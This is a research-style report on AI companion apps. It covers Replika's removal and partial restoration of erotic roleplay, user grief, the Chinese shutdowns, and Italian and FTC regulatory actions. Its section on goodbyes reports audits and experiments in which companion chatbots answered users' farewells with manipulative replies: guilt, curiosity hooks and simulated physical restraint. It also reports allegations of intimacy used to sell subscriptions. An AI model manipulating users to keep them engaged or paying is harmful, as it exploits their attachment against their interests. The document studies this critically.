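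On March 24, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before February 1 could switch back to the earlier version, as Tong (2023) reported for Reuters. Later customers did not get that choice, but Kuyda promised them a separate romance app.

Subscribers had paid about $70 for a year of Pro or $300 for life. Someone who bought a year in January could have lost the feature they wanted within weeks. According to giovanh, Luka gave no automatic refunds, so customers had to dispute the charge with Apple.

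Users were reacting to more than the loss of sex, as many also found ordinary conversation worse. One man, who had used Replika for over three years, wrote that he had to check every comment in case it triggered a scripted reply. A company representative told PC Gamer that the new filters had caused several bugs, since fixed, and that Replika was also moving to a more advanced language model.

### Kuyda's explanation and the advertisements

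Kuyda's main explanation was that Luka could not make unfiltered models safe for everyone. She said Replika would limit itself to "PG-13 romance". In *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong reports for Reuters that Kuyda denied that either investors or the Italian data protection authority had prompted the decision. On February 3, just as users were noticing the change, the authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data.

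Kuyda said the filters had been planned long before that order, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. Problems that users noticed in January support her account. But if Luka was already planning the filters, her assurance that nothing would be taken away is hard to explain, unless she meant only the new language model. In July she gave a partly commercial reason for the change, telling Kahn's audience at a Fortune conference that it made the chatbots "commercially acceptable" to most users.

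Luka also denied having sold sexual content. "We never promised any adult content," Kuyda told Reuters. A spokesperson told Futurism, "We don't offer sexual interactions and will never do so" (Al-Sibai, *Users Furious as AI Girlfriend App Suddenly Shuts Down Sexual Conversations*).

Motherboard (2023), Vice's technology site, reported that users responded by collecting Replika's sexual advertisements, which often targeted single people. Kuyda acknowledged that Luka had briefly advertised NSFW pictures alongside an experiment in sending users "hot selfies". She said she did not consider the pictures sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. Users and Kuyda agree that the ads ran but disagree about how long they ran and what Luka promised in them.

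Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Reuters that the company put more emphasis on sexting and roleplay once it realized they could increase subscriptions. This is the most direct public allegation from an insider that Luka used sexual content to sell subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. Rodichev was by then running another chatbot company, which gives him a possible motive to criticize Luka, but he had worked at Replika for seven years.

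### Reddit posts before and after the removal

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They split the posts at February 3 and used software to classify the tone of each one.

| Posts on Replika forums | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
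| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Negative posts as a share of all posts | 25% | 38% |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts containing the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The removal of sexual content almost certainly caused the increase in anger and talk of refunds. The increase was sudden and large, and many of the posts were about the change itself.

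The mental health figures are weaker evidence. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the fivefold rise as causal evidence that changing an app can harm users' mental health. But the researchers counted phrases such as "PTSD" and "I feel alone", which people may use about an old problem or somebody else's. The number of posts also quadrupled, so the people writing in February may have differed from those writing in January. The study didn't compare these counts with counts from the forum of a companion app that had not changed.

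Other studies of the forum also suggest that updates matter a great deal to users. *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes work by Rocha, who read several years of discussions there and found that updates were a particularly emotional topic. A 2024 study by Hanson and Bolthouse takes its title from a complaint that Replika without erotic roleplay is like Grand Theft Auto without guns or cars.

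### Surveys of Replika users

De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 145 Replika users in the United States and Canada about a month after the restoration. All had noticed the removal, and 81% had switched back to their original companion. Switching back is better evidence of demand than an angry post, because users had to do something to get the old version back.

The more strongly people agreed that their Replika was no longer the same one, the more they reported mourning it, having worse mental health and wanting a refund. In written comments, 28% described some decline in mental health or well-being. One person said Replika had been a safe space, but its new coldness felt like "every abusive relationship".

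The respondents came from Reddit, and 88% regarded their Replika as a partner, compared with only 37% in another survey that the same researchers posted to Replika forums. The 81% therefore applies to people who were unusually invested in romance, not to Replika's customers in general. Most of the associations also appeared among the 17 respondents whose relationship with their Replika was less romantic. This suggests that users lost more than sex, but 17 people is a very small group.

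In a further study, 101 users rated their relationship with Replika as closer than the one with a close friend, but less close than the one with a close family member. In another, 120 users imagined permanently losing seven things and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn each. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet, 54 for a favorite app and 47 for a favorite brand.

Replika leads other products, but only modestly. People who rate how much they would mourn a favorite app at 54 out of 100 are probably using the scale generously. The researchers also recruited this group through Replika's official channels, with help from its CEO, which would tend to attract loyal customers.

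In a later experiment with users of various companion apps, users were less likely to feel that their companion had become a different one if they had the option to return to the original. This supports Luka's decision to offer that option, although it had already left its users without it for seven weeks.

### China in the summer of 2026

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down AI companion services to comply with Chinese national rules that took effect on July 15, 2026. The Associated Press article *'I still miss him'* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and said it was as if their parents had forced them to separate.

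Some users uninstalled the apps in protest. Others uploaded their chat histories to different apps to try to re-create their partners, or urged people to call the authorities and the companies. ByteDance directed its users to another of its apps, which offers personalized characters and stories, but Li said it wasn't the same. Fortune's headline for the story refers to "millions" of bereft users, a number that is not in the Associated Press text.

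Luka maintained that the Replika decision was its own, so angry customers could press the company to reverse it, and they largely succeeded. A Chinese company that restored its old service, however, would risk breaking the law. The Chinese closures are also weak evidence about profit, because the companies did not choose them.

People can evidently grieve for a companion whether or not they have lost a sexual service. Replika's companions survived but stopped having sex, while the Chinese companions disappeared altogether, and the Associated Press does not describe sexual content as part of what Li missed. Similarly, when an app called Soulmate closed in 2023, a user named Mike told a researcher that he felt he was "losing the love of my life", according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*.

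### Real value and real dependence

Users may have been distressed because they had lost something that was good for them. A Norwegian woman in her 50s told Longreads that her chatbot, Max, had helped her manage lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks. A Replika user quoted by The Decoder said that sex with a chatbot, without pressure from another person, had made them "incredibly happy" and taught them to be vulnerable again.

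The other explanation is that users had come to depend on a product they couldn't easily leave, so the company could hurt them by changing it. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022) analyzed 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 about Replika and mental health. Some users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions that they had to attend to. People wrote these posts before the removal, so anger about it can't have influenced them.

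Grief alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that a companion is worth $100 a year to someone who has never had one, and that a year later the same person is so attached that they would pay $250 to avoid losing it. The first $100 is the value of the service, and the other $150 is extra bargaining power that attachment has given the company. Mourning suggests that someone would pay a lot to keep their companion, but they could mourn just as deeply if having one had been worth almost nothing to them beforehand.

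Both explanations can be true of the same person, because the comfort that makes a companion valuable also makes it painful to lose. Max's user "married" him in the app, which involved buying a wedding ring from its store. She may have been glad to buy it, but the sale also depended on her attachment.

Kuyda touched on the same point in an early 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, when she asked what people would pay to have a best friend "or to not have them taken away". She was explaining how much a companion could matter, but the amount people would pay is also what a company could charge if it controlled the friend.

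The events of 2023 show that Luka had this power, but not that the company used it to raise prices. Neither Reuters nor Motherboard mentions an extra charge for getting the old version back. Customers had some power too, since their protests preceded a reversal that Kuyda had ruled out in February. But Travis Butterworth, a Denver man who had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, was still uneasy after he got her back and wondered if the developers would let her become "an obsolete model".

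### What happened to subscriptions

No before-and-after revenue figures for Replika appear to be public. The company told Reuters in March 2023 that it had 250,000 paying subscribers, and by July it claimed 500,000.

If both numbers are right, subscriptions doubled while new customers had no access to erotic roleplay in the main app. That would count against the idea that Replika could grow only by selling sexual content. But the numbers are round, come from the company and may rest on different definitions of a subscriber. The first dates from after the removal, so there is no baseline from before it. Existing users had also regained erotic roleplay by July, and someone on an annual plan could stop using the app in February and still count as a subscriber until the plan ran out.

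Other commercial signs are mixed. Replika's Google Play rating fell to 3.3 in PC Gamer's region after a wave of one-star reviews, and this could have put off new customers. But many prominent investors avoid anything that resembles pornography. Reuters reported that Character.AI raised more than $200 million soon after removing such content from its app, though Character.AI said it had never supported pornography. A company might therefore gain from removing sexual content even if it lost subscribers.

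### Stopping the advances without removing the intimacy

Replika's February filters blocked sexual scenes that subscribers asked for, but did not reliably stop the chatbot from making advances. In an open letter to Kuyda that giovanh reproduces, a user complained that the companion "still tries to initiate intimacy" and then shuts the conversation down if the user responds. New users still saw prompts to pay for romantic selfies.

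In the Google Play reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, complaints of harassment fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features. A narrower change might have achieved much of the same reduction. Luka could have stopped the chatbot from starting anything romantic or sexual until the user had chosen a romantic relationship, and replaced blurred previews with a plain description and a price on a settings page. Subscribers who wanted erotic roleplay would have kept it, and those who, like Butterworth, enjoyed a companion that took the lead could have turned that on.

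The open letter proposed something similar, an optional switch between language models. Kuyda objected that nobody yet knew how to make unfiltered models safe for everyone, and a switch would not keep children out unless the company also checked ages. But in March Luka offered two versions of Replika to different groups of accounts, so running them side by side was technically possible. Under the narrower change, the company would mainly have lost sales to people who would not have looked for intimacy if the chatbot hadn't offered it first.

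## What controlled experiments show

Randomized experiments show that a clingy or teasing reply can keep people chatting after they say goodbye, and that a warmer chatbot can increase attachment without measurably improving well-being. No published experiment appears to have tested an intimacy paywall.

### How six apps answered a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, and in more than half of the longest ones. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave, especially a very engaged one.

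The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a message saying it was leaving. They recorded the companion's reply and ran this test 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they nearly always agreed.

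| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share | Showed ads | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | No | No |

The overall rate was 31% of 1,200 farewells. The paper's abstract gives it as 37%, which is the rate for the five apps other than Flourish (374 of 1,000).

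The researchers chose Flourish, a wellness app, expecting it to behave differently. Its rate of zero shows that a companion can let users leave, but the absence of paid extras may not be the reason, because Flourish also differs from the others in purpose and personality. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five, although it has published its method for rewarding replies that keep users talking. However, the researchers reached Chai through a programming interface, where its replies may differ from those in the app.

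The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. Some may have been possessive because their descriptions included that trait. That explanation is less plausible for Replika, which offers a single companion.

The manipulative replies used six tactics:

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
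| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Curiosity hook | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Writes as if it could physically stop the user | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The paper's name for the curiosity hook is "fear of missing out".

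### Why people stayed

Three experiments followed, with 3,458 US adults in the final samples (the abstract gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4-based companion called Jessie and then had to send a goodbye. They were randomly assigned to receive either a kind farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

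After the kind farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After the curiosity hook, in which Jessie mentioned wanting "to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four replies led to about 1 to 1.5 messages and 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's headline figure, "up to 14×", is the increase in messages after the hook, which is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after the kind farewell. On average, people stayed 82 seconds longer after the hook than after the kind farewell.

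Participants then rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity statistically explained part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, which suggests angry people sent a quick protest and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of these effects. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the replies worked, because the researchers randomized the replies but not the feelings.

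The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of participants answered politely. One person, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". A reward model like Chai's would count these messages in favor of the chatbot's reply that prompted them.

The second experiment compared the hook with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked equally well after both, raising curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and leaving enjoyment unchanged at about 57. A company evidently doesn't need weeks of familiarity to hold someone's attention for another minute. But 15 minutes is still a short acquaintance, so neither experiment shows how guilt would affect someone who has had the same companion for a year.

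### From an offered selfie to a teaser

In one of the curiosity hooks De Freitas and colleagues describe, the companion mentions that it took a selfie today and asks if the user, who is leaving, wants to see it. A blurred photo used as a teaser works in much the same way. In both cases, the user learns that something personal exists but has to act to see it.

The experiments therefore make it more plausible that a teaser can get people to tap on a picture, including people who were about to close the app and wouldn't especially enjoy staying. They don't show that the same people would pay. Participants could satisfy their curiosity for free, whereas a price gives users a reason to reconsider. A payment screen could also turn curiosity into annoyance. None of the replies tested was sexual or offered a picture.

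### What the tactics cost the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. The table shows these ratings alongside the number of messages sent after each reply in the first experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app | Negative word of mouth | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
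|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or kind | 0.23 | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |

Emotional neglect seems a poor tactic for the company, since it produced the smallest gain in messages and nearly the most harm to the company. The curiosity hook produced the largest gain, and its harm to the company didn't differ reliably from the neutral reply's on any measure. The paper suggests that hooks may prolong use "without detection", but participants rated all five replies, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral one, so they apparently noticed the hook and didn't hold it against the company.

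Even a small risk of losing subscribers could outweigh the gain from longer chats. Suppose advertisers pay $1 per 1,000 minutes, as in the invented revenue example earlier. The hook's extra 82 seconds would earn about a seventh of a cent, so losing a single $10 monthly payment would cancel the gain from roughly 7,300 such goodbyes. On these figures, begging and restraint would lose money unless they almost never drove a subscriber away, while the hook could be profitable.

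That conclusion depends on what people said they would do after reading one exchange. Someone who hears about "one more thing" every night may get tired of it and cancel.

The mix of tactics in the audit also doesn't look carefully calculated for profit. The hook made up only 16% of manipulative replies, while premature exit and emotional neglect were both more common, even though they held people for less time. Patterns the chatbots learned from fiction or user-written personas would explain this mix at least as well as a deliberate sales strategy.

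### A month with a warmer chatbot

The best evidence on attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, between April and June 2025. They randomly varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship, whether the conversations were about personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

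To control the chatbot's warmth, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B as it processed the conversation:

adjusted activity = original activity + λ × vector

At λ = −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved normally, and at +1 it was most relationship-seeking, with jokes, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and claims of lived experience. The definition of relationship-seeking did not include sexual content. Unlike a written instruction, the vector held up well when simulated users asked the chatbot to change its style. But raising λ also made the model more likely to agree with users, so some of the effects may come from flattery.

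In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding versions, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Short tests like Chai's three-hour model comparisons would not show this decline.

Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Each week, participants rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. They rose in every group and faster with those versions, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. But participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

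By Kirk and colleagues' count, 23% of participants grew sadder about the endings while liking the chatbot less. They compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with a relationship-seeking version than with a relationship-avoiding one, or one more person in every 23. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the difference was one more person in every 11.

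The researchers call this a dependency profile, which is a strong term because they classified people by the direction of the changes, so a participant whose ratings barely moved could still qualify. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but no convincing proof of true attachment or of a distinct behavioral addiction.

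A behavioral test gave less clear results than the questionnaires. At the end, participants could spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. People with relationship-seeking chatbots were no more likely, on average, to stay to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones.

The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm over that period, but they don't rule out serious harm to a few people. Participants who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

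Two results suggest that making a companion more intimate may not always earn a company more. Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at full strength, so more intimacy can put people off. Memory, which Replika and other apps charge for, had little effect on attachment even though participants clearly noticed it.

The trial provides little evidence about spending, because the researchers paid people to take part and nobody had to pay for access. People who had used a relationship-seeking version said they were about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In a preliminary study, 297 people said what they would pay for a month with the model, but the question was hypothetical and came after a single conversation.

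### Where other trials agree and disagree

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. When time spent was held constant, those who used the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text.

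This trial doesn't necessarily contradict the one by Kirk and colleagues, because it compared speech with text as well as warmth with neutrality. Adjusting for time spent talking can also mislead, because the voice itself led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

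Evidence that warmth makes people feel closer to a chatbot is more consistent. In *I am here for you* (2025), an experiment with adolescents, a relational chatbot scored higher than a more openly artificial one for closeness, trust and liking, but not for helpfulness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found that AI could create more closeness than a human partner, but only when participants believed it was human. Companion app users know they are talking to software, so that advantage may not carry over to them.

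Exposure to AI emotional support may also create demand for it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day ChatGPT trial in which talking to the chatbot shifted people's preferences toward AI emotional support, even if they had not chosen it.

Trials have found little lasting benefit for loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that three weeks with a companion had no significant effect on loneliness or social health compared with playing word games. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that daily texting with a random person reduced loneliness more than chatting with a highly supportive chatbot. But these trials assigned people a chatbot, and someone who seeks one out may benefit more.

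### The missing experiment on intimacy paywalls

Chai's *Paywall Optimization* describes the closest live test, in which the company redesigned its payment screen to explain the subscription more clearly and promote a free trial. Some new iPhone users saw the old screen and others saw the new one. After two weeks, the new design had produced over 20% more buyers. The test did not vary the conversation that led to the screen, and Chai did not report whether buyers regretted subscribing.

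Researchers outside the industry can run controlled experiments if a company cooperates. Chicago Booth describes a field experiment that began in January 2019 on a Chinese app for educational articles and books. Users who had to pay for all content were more likely to subscribe than users who kept some free content. Free content offered as a teaser can therefore reduce sales.

A test of the intimacy paywall would need at least four groups, all offered the same subscription at the same price:

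| Group | What participants experience |
|---|---|
| Intimacy paywall | The companion flirts and sends a blurred picture that only subscribers can see |
| Free intimacy | The companion flirts in the same way and sends the picture unblurred |
| Story paywall | The companion stops an adventure story at its climax, and only subscribers can continue |
| Plain offer | The companion stays friendly, and a settings page lists romance with its price |

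Comparing the intimacy paywall with the plain offer would show how much spending comes from using an advance to sell. The story paywall would show whether intimacy sells better than other interrupted scenes. The free intimacy group would show whether the charge itself leaves people worse off. Making half the offers on the second day and half in the fourth week would test whether attachment increases spending.

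An experiment with a friendly companion would need to check how warm users find it, because they may see warmth where the designers intended none. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants rated a chatbot designed to be neutral 4.78 for warmth, not far below the 5.66 they gave one designed to be warm.

Participants should spend their own money, up to a fixed limit. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), an experiment on chatbot personality, had people divide a virtual €10 between two charities, but people may give away money they have just received more freely than their own.

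Regret is harder to measure, because a buyer who keeps a subscription may be satisfied or just attached. *PRISM-X* (2026) offers one solution, a bidding method in which participants state the most they would pay for a subscription. If the bid is at or above a price they don't know, they buy at that price, and otherwise they buy nothing. Since the bid can't change the price, participants do best by bidding honestly. If someone pays $10 during a charged scene but bids only $4 for the same subscription the next morning, the $6 difference is a rough measure of how much the scene raised the amount they would pay. Comparing bids from before the first chat and after four weeks would also show how much attachment had raised the price a company could charge.

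For ethical reasons, the participants would have to be adults who had agreed in advance to romantic content. The experiment would therefore leave out people who wanted only a friend, the group that complains most about unwanted advances.

An experiment on paywalled intimacy would have to be large. If the paywall raised the share of users who subscribe from 3% to 4.5%, researchers would need about 2,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harm to the extra buyers would be much harder to detect because they would be only 1.5% of their group. Even if each of them lost half a standard deviation of well-being, a substantial drop, the group average would barely change, and detecting that change would take roughly 280,000 people per group. Academic researchers could use far fewer people by recruiting those who already pay for companion apps and are likely to buy again,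 but the results might not apply to people facing a paywall for the first time.

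## What regulators' decisions and complaints establish

Regulators can demand internal documents that auditors and academic researchers never see, but none appears to have ruled publicly on whether a companion app may use romantic or sexual advances to sell subscriptions. Italy fined Replika's maker, Luka, for breaking data protection law. In the United States, three advocacy groups have accused Luka of a practice very close to an intimacy paywall, and the government has sued companies behind other kinds of apps for using fake messages to sell subscriptions.

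### Italy's case against Luka

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante privacy (Garante), enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The Garante's case against Luka took more than two years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2023 | The Garante orders Luka to stop processing data about people in Italy, citing risks to children, and Luka blocks Replika there |
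| June 22, 2023 | The Garante suspends the order on six conditions |
| February 27, 2024 | The Garante formally accuses Luka, which neither replies nor asks for a hearing |
| April 10, 2025 | The Garante finds three sets of violations |
| May 19, 2025 | The Garante announces a €5 million fine and a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model |

The June 2023 conditions were mostly about age checks and privacy. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy notice, ask for their age, stop rejected minors from immediately entering a different birth date, and make it easy for people to see or delete their data. It also had to submit plans for keeping under-18s out and for letting users flag inappropriate replies.

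Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the final decision, judges the app as it stood on February 2, 2023. It found that:

1. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of personal data. The GDPR allows six, including consent and the performance of a contract, and a company must choose one before it starts. Luka's privacy notice mentioned consent and providing the service only in general terms, and gave no basis for using people's data to develop its language model.
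2. The privacy notice was inadequate. It was only in English, did not say how long Luka kept data, and told children under 13 to stay away without explaining that the service was for adults.
3. Luka did not check ages. The app asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who revealed that they were minors.

Luka disputed the last point in 2023, saying that its mobile app already kept out under-18s. The Garante concluded that Luka had introduced age checks only after the block. It also dropped a charge about children's consent to the use of their data, because Luka did not offer the service to minors.

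By April 2025 Luka had corrected the first violation, but the age checks still had gaps. A user who had lied about their age to join could later enter their real birth date in their profile and keep using the app. Users could also avoid the 24-hour wait after a failed age check by opening a private browser window and entering a new email address, even an invented one. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the privacy notice and the age checks.

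### What the decision says about sex and payment

In its findings, the Garante treated sexual content only as a danger to minors, who might receive explicit replies because nobody had checked their age. The findings do not mention blurred pictures, upgrade messages or prices. The published version omits some passages, but EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, lists every article that Luka infringed, and all of them concern the handling of personal data. The decision therefore does not establish whether Luka sold intimacy unfairly.

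The decision summarizes letters in which Luka described its paywall to the Garante. In May 2023 the company wrote that it had put all adult content behind the paywall, out of reach of minors. It also listed charging for "romantic" content among its methods of controlling inappropriate material. In June it proposed two versions of Replika for Italy, a free one and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content, and argued that entering a payment card would serve as an extra age check.

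These letters are hard to reconcile with a Luka spokesperson's statement to the press a few months earlier that the company did not offer sexual interactions. Luka may have meant different things by "adult content" and "sexual interactions". Either way, the company confirmed to a regulator that romance was a paid feature.

A payment card check would not keep minors from seeing free teasers, and the Garante's findings do not address Luka's argument. If other regulators accept that argument, more companies under pressure to protect minors could charge for romance, because the paywall would count as a safety measure. Chai has gone further in Australia, where it requires a subscription for its companions.

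In the letters, Luka also said it improved its model using reactions such as "love" and "offensive", users' ratings of whether a conversation had left them happy, neutral or sad, and snippets of conversation for context. It said it removed identifying details first. It did not list purchases or conversation length. Luka added that it had trained its models to keep inappropriate content from emerging or escalating. The decision reports Luka's statements without confirming them, and the statements don't cover scripted sales messages.

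### Luka's appeal and two other Italian cases

Both the decision and the press release about the fine, Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), carry a note that an appeal is pending, and neither gives the outcome.

The separate inquiry into training covers the whole life cycle of Replika's model. According to the press release, the Garante asked Luka what types of data it used, how it had assessed the risks and whether it had anonymized the data. The answers could show whether Luka trained its chatbot on payment records, although the Garante's stated concern is whether Luka handled personal data lawfully.

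A ruling about ChatGPT may affect the appeal. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI. It did so because the Garante was the wrong authority to decide the case, and it did not rule on OpenAI's other objections.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of that country. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Irish authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian authority, the Garante, still had its case open. The Garante fined OpenAI that November. It argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the Irish recognition. The court disagreed, holding that the whole case moves to the new lead authority if the company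 creates an EU establishment at any time before the final decision.

Luka made a similar argument to the Garante, saying that the Dutch authority should take the lead because Luka had employees in the Netherlands, including people who made decisions about its products and data. If Luka can prove that it had a genuine Dutch establishment before April 10, 2025, the Rome court's reasoning would favor annulling its fine too, even though the violations date from 2023.

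Luka's case seems weaker on the facts. The Irish authority had formally recognized OpenAI, but Luka did not give the Garante the name of a Dutch company or any document showing that one existed. Its privacy notice and terms of service did not mention the Netherlands. The Rome ruling also doesn't bind other Italian courts, and Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written just after the annulment, noted that the Garante might appeal.

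If Luka won on this ground, the fine would be cancelled, but the court would not have decided whether Luka had checked users' ages. A win also would not undo the changes Luka made after the 2023 block. Cross-Border Data Forum makes a similar point about OpenAI, which added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. For companion apps, too, the threat of losing a national market may matter more than a fine imposed two years later.

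In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, €158,000, about 3% of Luka's fine. IT之家's *Character.AI 因数据和未成年人保护问题在意大利被罚 15.8 万欧元* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives three grounds, none of which concerns selling: deficient information for users, a late assessment of data protection risks and a delay in appointing an EU representative. The Garante also found problems with age checks and the protection of minors, whom the company had allowed to use open-ended chat until late 2025. It ordered Character Technologies to make its age checks work, stop banned minors from signing up again and make minors' profiles private by default.

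### The complaint to the FTC about Replika

The January 2025 complaint to the FTC directly addresses selling. In it, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode accused Luka of unfair and deceptive practices. Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate a company this way, and the request does not start a case, so the claims below are allegations.

| Allegation | Evidence in public accounts of the complaint | Other public evidence |
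|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sends a blurred "romantic" image, and tapping it opens an offer of the premium version | A description of the sequence, with no count of how often it happened | App reviews from 2022 and 2023 describe it, and Replika's help page lists unblurred photos as a paid benefit |
| Upgrade messages arrive at emotionally or sexually charged moments | None described | Some reviewers met an offer after romantic talk, others almost at once |
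| Ads misstate research and use invented testimonials | Ads showed real people's social media handles to make the testimonials look genuine | None discussed in earlier sections |
| Human-like design makes users dependent | Chatbots with backstories and a diary of "feelings" | Trials of other chatbots found that warmth increased attachment |

The second allegation is the hardest to assess because the phrase "emotionally or sexually charged" doesn't separate emotional conversations from sexual ones. Luka charged for sexual conversation, so an offer in the middle of a sexual scene may mean only that the user had reached a paid feature. An offer just after someone had described a bereavement would be much more suspicious, because no paid feature would explain it.

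Luka wrote to the Garante in March 2023 that it did not use conversations for advertising or marketing. If Replika later timed its upgrade messages based on what users had written, Luka would have to reconcile that with its statement. It might answer that an upgrade message inside its own app is not marketing, or that the messages followed a fixed schedule.

Tech Justice Law Project devotes much of its own summary to the advertising, including unproven promises of therapeutic benefit, language teaching and financial coaching. These allegations may be the easiest to prove, because an investigator can check whether an ad quotes a real customer but can't establish from one screenshot why a chatbot flirted.

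Replika did not answer Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had said in response to some earlier criticism in 2024, "You just can't account for every single possible thing that people say in chat." That is a fair defense of a language model's unpredictable replies, but a weak defense of the payment screen, because the company designed it.

The FTC is not known to have taken any public action against Luka after the complaint. This is weak evidence about what the agency thinks of it, because an investigation can stay private for a long time. The makers of Sendit, a messaging app for teenagers, learned of an FTC investigation around June 2024, more than a year before the government sued them.

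The FTC's priorities had also changed by then. In a September 2024 dissent about targeted advertising, which Chow quotes, Andrew Ferguson wrote that regulators should "avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. A complaint based on emotional dependence may do badly under a chairman with that view, but one about false advertising or a hidden price would not require the agency to judge anyone's feelings.

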